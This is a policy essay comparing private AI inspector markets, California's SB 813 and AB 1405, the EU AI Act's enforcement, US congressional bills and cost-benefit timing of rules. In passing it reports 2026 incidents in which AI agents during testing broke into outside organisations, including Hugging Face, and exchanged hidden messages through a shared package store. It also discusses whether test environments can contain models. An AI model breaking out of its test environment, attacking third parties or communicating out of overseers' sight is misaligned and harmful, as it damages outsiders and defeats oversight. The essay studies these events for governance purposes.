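Bova and colleagues compare this market with a public regulator that inspects companies directly, catches the same 60% of cheats and never cuts back on inspections. When the risk of disaster is high, the public regulator does better, and all developers take precautions. Private inspectors sometimes become complacent, because they can save money by checking less once developers have behaved well for long enough. Developers then start cheating again.

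The result is different when the risk is low. At a 10% risk, two developers expect a combined payoff of 135 if they race without precautions and 98 if both are careful. They gain so much from racing that even careful inspection no longer deters them. The public regulator still catches them and slows them down, which lowers their combined payoff by about 37. A careful private inspector would have to catch both developers to keep its fee, so it would expect to lose 0.57. It therefore stops investing, and the race goes ahead. The paper concludes that regulatory markets cope better with uncertainty "because they can fail".

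This is the paper's most interesting result, but relying on it would be dangerous. The inspectors give up when they can't deter the developers, which doesn't mean the risk is worth taking. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developers. Suppose it hurts outsiders too. Direct inspection costs the developers 37 and lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 6.4%, so it is worthwhile if outsiders would lose more than about 1,000 in a disaster, or ten times the prize. Private inspectors would still give up, because their fees don't depend on what outsiders lose.

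A larger fee would partly solve this. If the government paid more than about 2.8, careful inspection would be profitable even when both developers always cheated. Bova and colleagues find that larger payments are justified when the harm to outsiders is great, and that over-regulation is then only a minor concern. So even with private inspectors, a government that doesn't know how dangerous a model is still has to guess when it sets the fee.

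The comparison is also unfair to the public regulator, because the model makes it keep inspecting even when this achieves nothing, whereas a real agency could stop. The simulation's 50 inspectors and 50 companies gradually copy their most successful peers, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and each can plan ahead.

The paper's numbers should not guide policy directly. In its illustration for large language models, the average risk of disaster is about 50% and skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast, so inspection would mostly cause over-regulation. As the paper notes, a 50% chance of disaster can look acceptable only because the calculation ignores everyone except the developers. It is also unknown what share of unsafe behaviour real inspectors would catch. In the model, inspection works best when they catch around 60%, since a much lower rate doesn't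 deter anyone and a much higher one discourages developers from taking worthwhile risks.

### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI inspectors. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when the proposal came out, sponsored SB 813, but the law that passed is much weaker than either proposal.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency chooses the inspectors. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must show that it has technical expertise, can assess the risks of an AI system and is independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result, which seems to forbid extra pay for finding problems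 as well as for approving a system.

Under the law's explicit terms, no company has to hire one of these inspectors. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary.

An earlier version of the bill contained a safe harbour, a legal presumption that might have protected certified developers in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final law omits it. The fact that an audit took place is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI, so a developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find against the developer.

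Companies therefore have little reason to volunteer. Ball expected a government-backed certificate to be valuable in itself because it would reassure corporate customers. But the agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

The law also addresses safety less than its title might suggest. It defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release a model whose dangers no state law covers. Under the June draft, as Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes it, a seven-member commission would have written its own safety standards, including an advanced set for companies that wanted to exceed the legal minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about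 every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission, and the agency mainly draws on standards that other bodies have published. California has left out the central part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which government decides what outcome the inspectors must achieve.

The other law, AB 1405, is compulsory, but for auditors and not for AI companies. From January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets rules for their independence:

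- An auditor can't have a financial or other interest in the company that would impair its judgement, though it may accept a reasonable fee.
- It can't audit anything that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign people who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
- People carrying out an audit can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

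An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from joining the company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could accept a job from the company within days of finishing a report. This is a serious weakness because it leaves auditors as exposed to capture as officials.

Registration is also weak evidence of competence. The law requires auditors to have the necessary skills, but they register by paying a fee and describing their services, methods and qualifications. The agency investigates after somebody complains, but the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company that hired it, so outsiders will rarely see enough to complain. The auditing firm's staff will see enough, and the law protects them if they report misconduct. An audit done only to satisfy the White House Accord probably falls outside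 the law, because the Accord isn't state law.

The state expected a 2025 version of the register to cost it $5m to $10m a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is very little compared with the harms at stake, but a register will not prevent much harm if nobody is tested.

Illinois requires audits without licensing the auditors, which is almost the opposite of California's approach of screening auditors whom no company has to hire. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), a law signed in Illinois in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The bill the legislature passed covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. They must give auditors the material they need and publish summaries of the findings, and the state's attorney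 general can read the reports. Under the bill, auditors are to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but such standards hardly exist for AI.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would combine private inspection with government oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that a federal centre would license the inspectors, and that large frontier developers would have to hire one to check them twice a year. The centre would receive the results, refer serious matters for enforcement and revoke licences. The inspectors would mainly check whether a developer complied with the act and whether its own safety plan was adequate, and the government still wouldn't define how much risk is acceptable.

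### Shopping for a lenient inspector

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed, even though American regulators had officially recognised the leading agencies. Official approval isn't enough to keep inspectors honest when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Bova and colleagues use the same example to show how complacent inspectors can miss new risks while giving a false impression of safety.

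Ball's answer is to punish the clients as well. If an inspector negligently passes a company that then causes serious harm, the government can revoke the inspector's licence, and all its other clients lose their safe harbour too. Suppose a lenient inspector has ten clients and saves each of them $20m a year, and the safe harbour is worth $300m to each. If each client has a 1% chance a year of causing a major accident, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them will. If revocation is certain to follow, each client expects to lose about $29m a year, which is more than the $20m it saves.

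But if companies think the government would revoke the licence only half the time, the expected loss is about $14m and the lenient inspector is worth hiring. They may well think so, because although the government can easily revoke the licence of an inspector with one small client, doing the same to one that inspects most of the frontier developers would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The penalty is therefore least believable for the largest inspectors, where it matters most. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each private regulator's market share, which would help, but a field with five or six large developers can't support many inspectors.

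A more thorough remedy would be for a public agency, rather than the developer, to choose each developer's inspector and pay the inspector from a fund to which all developers contributed. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 suggests pooled funding as one way to keep evaluators financially independent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Some of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods would be lost, because inspectors would no longer need to win customers, though they could still compete to impress the agency. Given what happened with credit ratings, that loss seems worth accepting for the most dangerous models, but perhaps not for hiring software.

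Like a public agency, private inspectors would have to hire from AI developers, and the new staff may still own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making inspectors' staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off inspectors' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. If these limits are strict, they could keep inspectors honest but leave them unable to do the work.

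### Who would want a safe harbour

Ball's scheme depends on companies wanting protection from lawsuits. A company whose leaders expect to transform the world economy may not care much about being sued. If the threat of damages doesn't make them more careful, protection from damages won't persuade them to accept an inspector. Inspectors could then certify the cautious companies while the most reckless one stays outside the scheme.

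One reply is that even founders who aren't deterred by lawsuits need customers, and a hospital or bank might insist on a certified model. This pressure could work for faults that customers care about, but a bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

A safe harbour can also attract companies for the wrong reason. It is most valuable to developers that lawsuits would otherwise hit hard, and those lawsuits often do some good. Protection also removes the incentive that lawsuits give a developer to do more than the standard requires. For catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, liability provides little incentive anyway, so the public loses less by giving it up, but the company also gains less. Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by making inspection compulsory, which leaves victims' right to sue unchanged, but their plan needs a legislature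 willing to compel some very powerful companies.

### What inspectors can measure

Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or enough people to do the work. They had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's own audits gave no warning of the break-ins of 2026. Testers who were better informed than any state inspector have therefore already missed serious misbehaviour.

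For frequent harms, a government can judge inspectors by results. If cars that one inspector has approved crash twice as often as the others, officials will notice within months. This doesn't work for catastrophes, because they are rare. If a good inspector keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.1% a year and a bad one lets it rise to 1%, the bad inspector still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the good one. Officials would learn almost nothing from the results and would have to judge the inspectors' methods instead.

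A precise numerical target can make matters worse if it measures the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Inspectors can check this easily, but a model could pass and still break into a stranger's computer when given a hacking task.

Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments test the inspectors, for example by trying to break into systems that an inspector has approved. An agency could go further by planting faults in a set of models and giving them to each inspector to examine. With 20 planted faults, an inspector that normally catches 30% of faults would find 12 or more only about one time in 200, while one that catches 60% would do so more than half the time. The agency could use the results to set fees and renew licences without waiting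 for a disaster. It would also learn roughly what share of unsafe behaviour inspectors catch, which is the number that matters most in the model by Bova and colleagues.

Inspectors tested on planted faults would be good at finding the kinds of fault the agency had thought of. Nobody had planned a test for what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, when they exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. An agency could add that behavior to its next set of planted faults, but only because METR had investigated it and published its findings. Inspectors' reports would therefore need to reach the licensing agency and the other inspectors, which California's laws don't require.

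## Writing public rules now or later

A law could require developers to send inspectors' findings to a public agency, or to keep test machines off the internet. A legislature that has the votes for such a law still has to decide when to pass it, because the law would cover models that nobody has built yet. If the legislature waits, it will know more about the danger but may no longer have the votes.

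### What waiting keeps open

The usual argument for waiting applies Arrow and Fisher's argument about developing land to making laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares the choice to a financial option, since regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. The argument assumes that a government can always make a rule later but can't easily remove one.

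Laws can stay in force after technology has made them obsolete. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which is still in force, because record companies feared that people would make perfect digital copies of music at home. The Act made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay a royalty on each machine and build in a system that blocks copies of copies. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. People copied music on their computers, which the Act didn't cover, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that it didn't cover an early MP3 player either.

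Governments have quickly dropped or delayed other rules. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Officials abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order it rested on. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act before that part took effect. How long a rule lasts seems to depend on its legal form and on who would lose from its removal.

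The difficulty of changing the law also weakens the case for waiting. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in the United States in 2023, and they use the figure to argue that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a ban on state AI laws. The figure is an equally good reason to doubt that Congress would pass a safety law promptly once the danger was clear, so the option to legislate later isn't worth much.

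Delay can also have irreversible effects. Harm may be permanent, as when a developer publishes dangerous model weights. A rule that would have caused little disruption at the start can become very disruptive once companies are large and many people depend on their products. Agencies also take years to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

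Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, use the same financial idea as Rinehart but reach a different conclusion. They treat regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, but they think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be close to existential. The value of keeping options open therefore doesn't by itself favour waiting, and policymakers also have to ask whether regulating too early or too late would be harder to correct.

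### When the rule and the damage both last

The economist Robert Pindyck (2000) studied this problem for pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. One reason to wait is that a policy against pollution often has sunk costs, such as a power company's spending on filters, which nobody can recover if the policy turns out to be unnecessary. But some pollution stays in the environment for decades, so each year of delay adds damage that no later policy can remove, which is a reason to act early. Theory alone can't settle which reason is stronger.

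Suppose that a technology has an even chance of being dangerous and that the government will find out in a year whether it is. If the technology is dangerous, it will do $6bn of harm this year and $18bn afterwards. A rule would cost $10bn to set up and would prevent all the harm from the day it starts. Setting it up now would prevent an expected $12bn of harm, for an expected net benefit of $2bn. If the government waits, it will set up the rule only if the technology turns out to be dangerous. There is a 50% chance that it will spend $10bn to prevent $18bn of harm, so waiting has an expected net benefit of $4bn.

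Now suppose that this year's harm causes another $6bn of damage that no later rule can prevent, perhaps because criminals keep a stolen copy of a model. Acting now is then worth $5bn, and waiting is still worth $4bn. The table adds two complications.

| Assumptions | Rule now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cost of the rule is permanent | $2bn | $4bn |
| This year's harm also leaves permanent damage | $5bn | $4bn |
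| Permanent damage, and nobody repeals a needless rule, which wastes another $10bn | $0 | $4bn |
| Permanent damage, and the legislature has only an even chance of acting after bad news | $5bn | $2bn |

If the government could be sure of acting promptly later, a rule now would be better when

p × D > (1 − p) × S

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *D* is the total damage from the delay, and *S* is the amount the rule would waste if the danger isn't real. With *D* at $12bn and *S* at $10bn, *p* has to be above 45%. If another rule would prevent the same damage but waste only $0.1bn, *p* only has to be above 0.8%.

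A legislature should therefore decide the timing separately for each rule. It has hardly any reason to delay requiring developers to disconnect test machines from the internet, because that rule wastes little if the danger turns out to be small, but a ban on models above a certain size could waste a great deal. An expiry date can reduce *S* because a needless law lapses unless somebody renews it, but it also gives opponents of a useful law a chance to end it by blocking renewal.

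### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold off on restrictive rules for now but immediately start building their ability to write good ones. They call this "radical optionality". It assumes that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what that would involve, that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

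They recommend several measures that governments could begin at once:

- Developers would publish what they can safely disclose and send more sensitive information to a government agency. Independent or government auditors would later check it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- Employees could report serious dangers to the government without retaliation, even if their company had broken no law. The extra protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.
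- Governments would test models themselves, support outside testers and set security standards that protect model weights from theft.
- Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need. The UK's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think that even this is far too little.
- Legislatures would let agencies update technical definitions, and could write rules that take effect only under conditions fixed in advance.

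In the invented example, preparation is valuable because it makes the government more likely to act in time. If it raised that chance from 50% to 90%, waiting would be worth $3.6bn instead of $2bn. Winter and Bullock go much further and want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify it. That argument would justify nearly any programme, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. Money may be a minor concern on this scale, but political capital and people who understand frontier models are scarce. An agency that assigns its few experts to reading reports will have fewer left to test models.

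The proposal also deals more with learning of a danger than with stopping one. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Their example is the US Department of War, which used or threatened such measures against Anthropic after a contract dispute. The risk of abuse is a good reason for caution, but an agency with excellent information and no power to act would have to ask Congress for a law in the middle of an emergency.

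Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a registry that would give a government a reserve power to stop businesses from using a dangerous AI model. Developers would confidentially register their most advanced models, disclosing the amount of computing power and data used, the tests run and the known risks, but at first they wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that buy AI would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has a permit. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and lawful customers would have to stop using the model. Meanwhile, the registry's staff would learn how the technology was developing. Suspension would do little about a model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests, because no customer is involved.

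### Too little, or too much

People who want strict rules now can object that the danger may arrive before the institutions are ready. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Winter and Bullock accept that governments may have to restrict AI once serious dangers appear, but they don't specify how serious. Someone who thinks the events of that summer were serious enough could agree with all four assumptions and still want restrictions immediately.

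Winter and Bullock reply that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the risk in the long run, because authoritarian states would continue their research. They add that AI could prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic. These are strong points against stopping AI development altogether, but not against a rule requiring developers to isolate their test machines.

They also tell supporters of stricter rules to back radical optionality anyway, because it has a realistic chance of becoming law. This is sensible advice if a reporting law makes a stronger one easier to pass later. But a mild law may persuade voters that the government has dealt with the problem, just as a voluntary promise can head off a campaign for regulation.

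The opposite objection is that government already has enough power. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, wants government to enforce existing laws and otherwise allow "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock, who discuss his view, answer that nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. The comparison supports their argument only if AI becomes comparably dangerous, which the two sides dispute.

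Critics also fear that an agency equipped to regulate will look for reasons to do so. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that someone might abuse the new powers, and the essay relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. A commenter on Bullock's article points to a different problem, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commenter thinks this will make it very hard to build an expert staff that lasts. A government that builds an agency to keep its options open also can't be sure that the next government will keep the agency.

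The two camps agree on more than they may realise. Rinehart argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Detection requires reports, tests and people who can understand them, and these are most of what Winter and Bullock want. Rinehart also admits that waiting has drawbacks for companies, which often prefer a clear federal rule to years of uncertainty and lawsuits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

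The European Union legislated early, so its law provides some evidence about the effects of doing so. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers that providers of such models must address, including biological and chemical incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks.

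The Act gives few details of how to do this. Most of them are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They took comments from about a thousand participants and held separate workshops with the developers of general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The rest must still comply, but have to prove it another way.

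Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Under that chapter, each company writes a safety framework and then a report on how each model complies with it, in more detail than California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act requires. Companies therefore write much of the standard, while the Commission's AI Office decides whether it is good enough. Whether the state leads depends on how often the Office rejects what companies submit.

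| Part of the EU's rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, but models on sale before then have until August 2027 |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025, about ten weeks late |
| Powers to investigate and fine model developers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Binding since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for older systems to add machine-readable marks |
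| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Added by amendment; in force since 2 December 2026 |

The new dates come from a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, summarised in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the package leaves the Office's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and the EU settled the new dates before the old August deadline. So a legislature can correct a law within months, at least when the correction gives companies more time. Nobody yet knows whether the EU could tighten its rules as quickly.

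### What the AI Office has done since August

The Office can now demand documents and access to a model for testing, and can order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $390m, based on the revenue it expected for 2025, compared with $1m per violation under California's SB 53.

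On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests are more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative before August, but says it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

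The Commission then began to mention stronger measures. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke into other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office is asking, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

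That is the right question, but the Office may lack the authority to act on the answer. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the break-ins. The outcome may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available there.

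If the lawyers are right, the EU's AI law, the most ambitious in force, doesn't cover the most alarming incidents so far. Legislators were mainly thinking of products that reach customers, and had no reason to expect that a model would attack outsiders during testing. This supports the argument for waiting, because a legislature writing the law after July 2026 would probably have covered testing. But because the EU had already legislated, it had an office that could demand answers within weeks, and it now has a clause it can amend.

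By early December, the Office's known actions were mainly requests for information. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A fine or an order to change how models are tested would be much better evidence that the Act works than another round of requests.

### Three proposals in Congress

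The United States has no equivalent law, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. States could keep their own stronger laws.

| Proposal | What the government would decide | What companies would still decide |
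|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Whether a model is too dangerous to allow | Their own safety standards, since the bill sets no binding federal ones |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Whether to approve each advanced model before release | How to develop a model that will win approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Whether to block a model, and whether to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most development choices, with government evaluators inside the company |

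The proposals differ most in what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act a company could release its model unless officials stepped in, so an agency with too few staff would tend to miss dangers. Under the MONITOR Act the company would have to wait for approval, so the same agency would tend to delay safe models. A legislature that expects its agency to be weak for the first few years should take this into account. It could, for example, require approval only for publishing a model's weights.

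The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the break-ins of 2026. It would place evaluators inside the companies during testing and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, a power nobody has used before. Officials would first need a way to measure that growth, and developers would have strong reason to dispute the measurements.

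None of this will happen soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in July 2027, they would start around January 2029. The delay would give the new regulator time to hire, but companies would lead the governance of AI in the meantime. Congress could shorten the wait by starting the evaluators and incident reports at once and delaying only the powers that require more expertise.

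### Whether private standards do better

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that legislatures should leave most of this work to private standards bodies. They claim only that these bodies do better than the realistic alternative. In their view, private standards adapt faster because they don't need formal rulemaking and the people who write them work with the technology every day. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws do.

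The history of the AI Act gives them a good example of law moving more slowly than technology. Lawmakers wrote the first draft assuming that each AI system would have a particular use. Then ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its release, and lawmakers had to rewrite the draft to cover general-purpose models.

Thresholds based on computing power are another of their examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones. By a common rule of thumb, the base model behind it took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the one in SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed four months earlier. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold or designate a model below it, but somebody there has to notice the model and go through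 the procedure.

Private bodies have been no faster at writing standards for AI. Mueller and Yoo say that the main international committee has worked on AI since 2017 and has issued dozens of standards, mostly on terminology and management. Many of them cost several hundred dollars to read. In Europe, the AI Act relies on private bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk systems. The Commission asked for these by April 2025, but they weren't ready, which was a large part of why the EU postponed the rules. A legislature that relies on private standards should therefore give an agency the power to write temporary ones if the private bodies are late.

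Mueller and Yoo's best evidence comes from the history of the internet. In the 1980s many governments backed a set of network standards that an international body had planned in advance. Engineers in a rival group insisted on seeing a working version before they approved anything, and their simpler standards won. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules for methods that nobody has tried, but it doesn't show that companies will follow a safety standard once it exists. Laptop makers have to follow the Wi-Fi standard because their laptops couldn't connect otherwise, whereas an AI developer can skip a safety test and still have a model that works perfectly well for the customer, even though it may harm someone else.

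The claim that developers are better informed also needs qualification, because the 2026 break-ins surprised both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine developers being caught off guard by their own advances. Regulators would probably have known even less, which is a reason to rely on private expertise, but the developers' surprise is also a reason for outside checks.

Openness doesn't always protect outsiders in a standards body either. Mueller and Yoo describe a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants. Even if most of these groups object to a proposal, the body can declare a consensus if nearly everyone else supports it and the body has genuinely tried to meet the objections. Requiring agreement within each category of participants would prevent this but would slow the work down. Industry can dominate public rulemaking too, so this risk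 is a reason to design standards bodies carefully rather than to avoid them.

Mueller and Yoo are partly right that private governance can spread across borders more easily than public regulation. A good test for dangerous biological knowledge can be useful in any country, whereas the AI Act applies only to the EU market. But that market is large, and foreign developers must obey the Act to sell there. No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord, but any that sells a general-purpose model in the EU is bound by the Act.

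Private bodies seem well suited to writing tests and common formats for reporting faults, which need frequent revision. They have been much less able to make reluctant companies use these tests and formats. A short law could require developers to test for a named danger and report the results, and let an agency choose among private tests as they improve.

### Signs of a failing rule

A threshold is out of date when a model below it can do the same dangerous things as models above it. An agency can check for this by regularly testing a few models below the threshold. It should also review the models above it, because as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold and take up inspectors' time. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency define "frontier model" for this reason. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100m to train, and changing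 that figure would have required another bill.

Paper compliance is harder to detect because the documents may be excellent. A company can have a safety framework, a model report and a representative in Brussels while its test machines are still connected to the internet. An agency could ask each developer to name a change it made because of its last risk assessment, such as delaying a release or repairing a test environment. A developer that can never name one is probably writing its assessments only to satisfy the regulator. The agency would also learn more from unannounced checks of the test machines than from a longer questionnaire.

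The shortage of staff is already visible in Europe. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare discusses, recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. National governments are also behind. According to 高, the deadline for telling the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcing the Act was August 2025, but only eight of the EU's 27 members had done so by March 2026.

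With only three investigators, METR produced the best public account of the July attack, but they had access to the company's records and knew what to look for. An agency with neither the access nor the expertise will depend on whatever the developer chooses to send it, however strict the law is.

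## Making the choice for three kinds of harm

A chatbot could misstate a shop's refund policy, an AI agent could break into a stranger's computers, and a model could help someone start a pandemic. These harms are so different that the arrangement that works best for one may be useless or wasteful for another.

The baseline for comparison is company policy alone. Another arrangement is worth having when the probability of harm is above that arrangement's break-even probability, *C*/(*H* × *s*). If several arrangements pass this test, the one with the largest gain after costs should be the main one. Inputs without a named source are invented for illustration.

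### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Suppose chatbots hold a billion customer-service conversations a year in one country, and wrong advice costs the customer $50 on average. If 0.1% of conversations cause such a loss, which is the low estimate, customers lose $50m a year. They lose $500m at the middle estimate of 1%, and $1.5bn at the high estimate of 3%.

Companies are well placed to deal with mistakes their chatbots make with customers. The customer usually notices the mistake, the company has a record of the conversation, and a refund repairs most of the damage. A company whose chatbot keeps making mistakes also loses business. Courts can settle the disputes that remain. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares.

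Suppose liability prevents 40% of the losses and adds $15m a year in legal costs. It can't prevent much more, because few people will make a claim for a $50 loss. A public rule requiring companies to test their chatbots might prevent 60%. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* suggests that a very broad bill could cost each company between $2m and $6m over ten years. Those figures came from four language models and vary widely, but at the middle of the range, a rule covering 1,000 companies would cost $400m a year. Licensed verifiers might prevent 50% for $200m. Prior approval of every chatbot might prevent 65% for $2bn, with most of that cost coming from delays to useful services.

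### Break-ins by AI agents

The harm here is a break-in that spreads through many organisations and costs outsiders $10bn, roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack cost in 2017. The break-ins of 2026 were far smaller. The three estimates of the chance of such a break-in in a given year are 1%, 10% and 40%.

Victims can restore their systems but can't undo the copying of their data. The developer may not notice the break-in for months, and outsiders bear most of the loss.

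Liability might prevent 10% of this harm for $20m a year, and licensed verifiers 30% for $100m. A narrow public rule would make developers disconnect their test machines from the internet and let an agency inspect without warning. It might prevent 50% for an assumed $100m, which is a plausible cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which argued for stricter rules, put the cost of the toughest version of the EU's requirements for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model. For ten models a year that cost $1bn each, that is $7m to $134m. Prior approval of every model might prevent 55% for $2bn.

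### AI help in causing a pandemic

Nobody can undo a pandemic or pay for one, and neither developers nor governments know enough about the danger on their own.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI. The chance rises to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%) if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

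In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic, including accidents, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

Only the increase is due to AI. It is 0.5 percentage points for Righetti's reviewers and 1.2 for the experts in the other study, so these can serve as the middle and high estimates.

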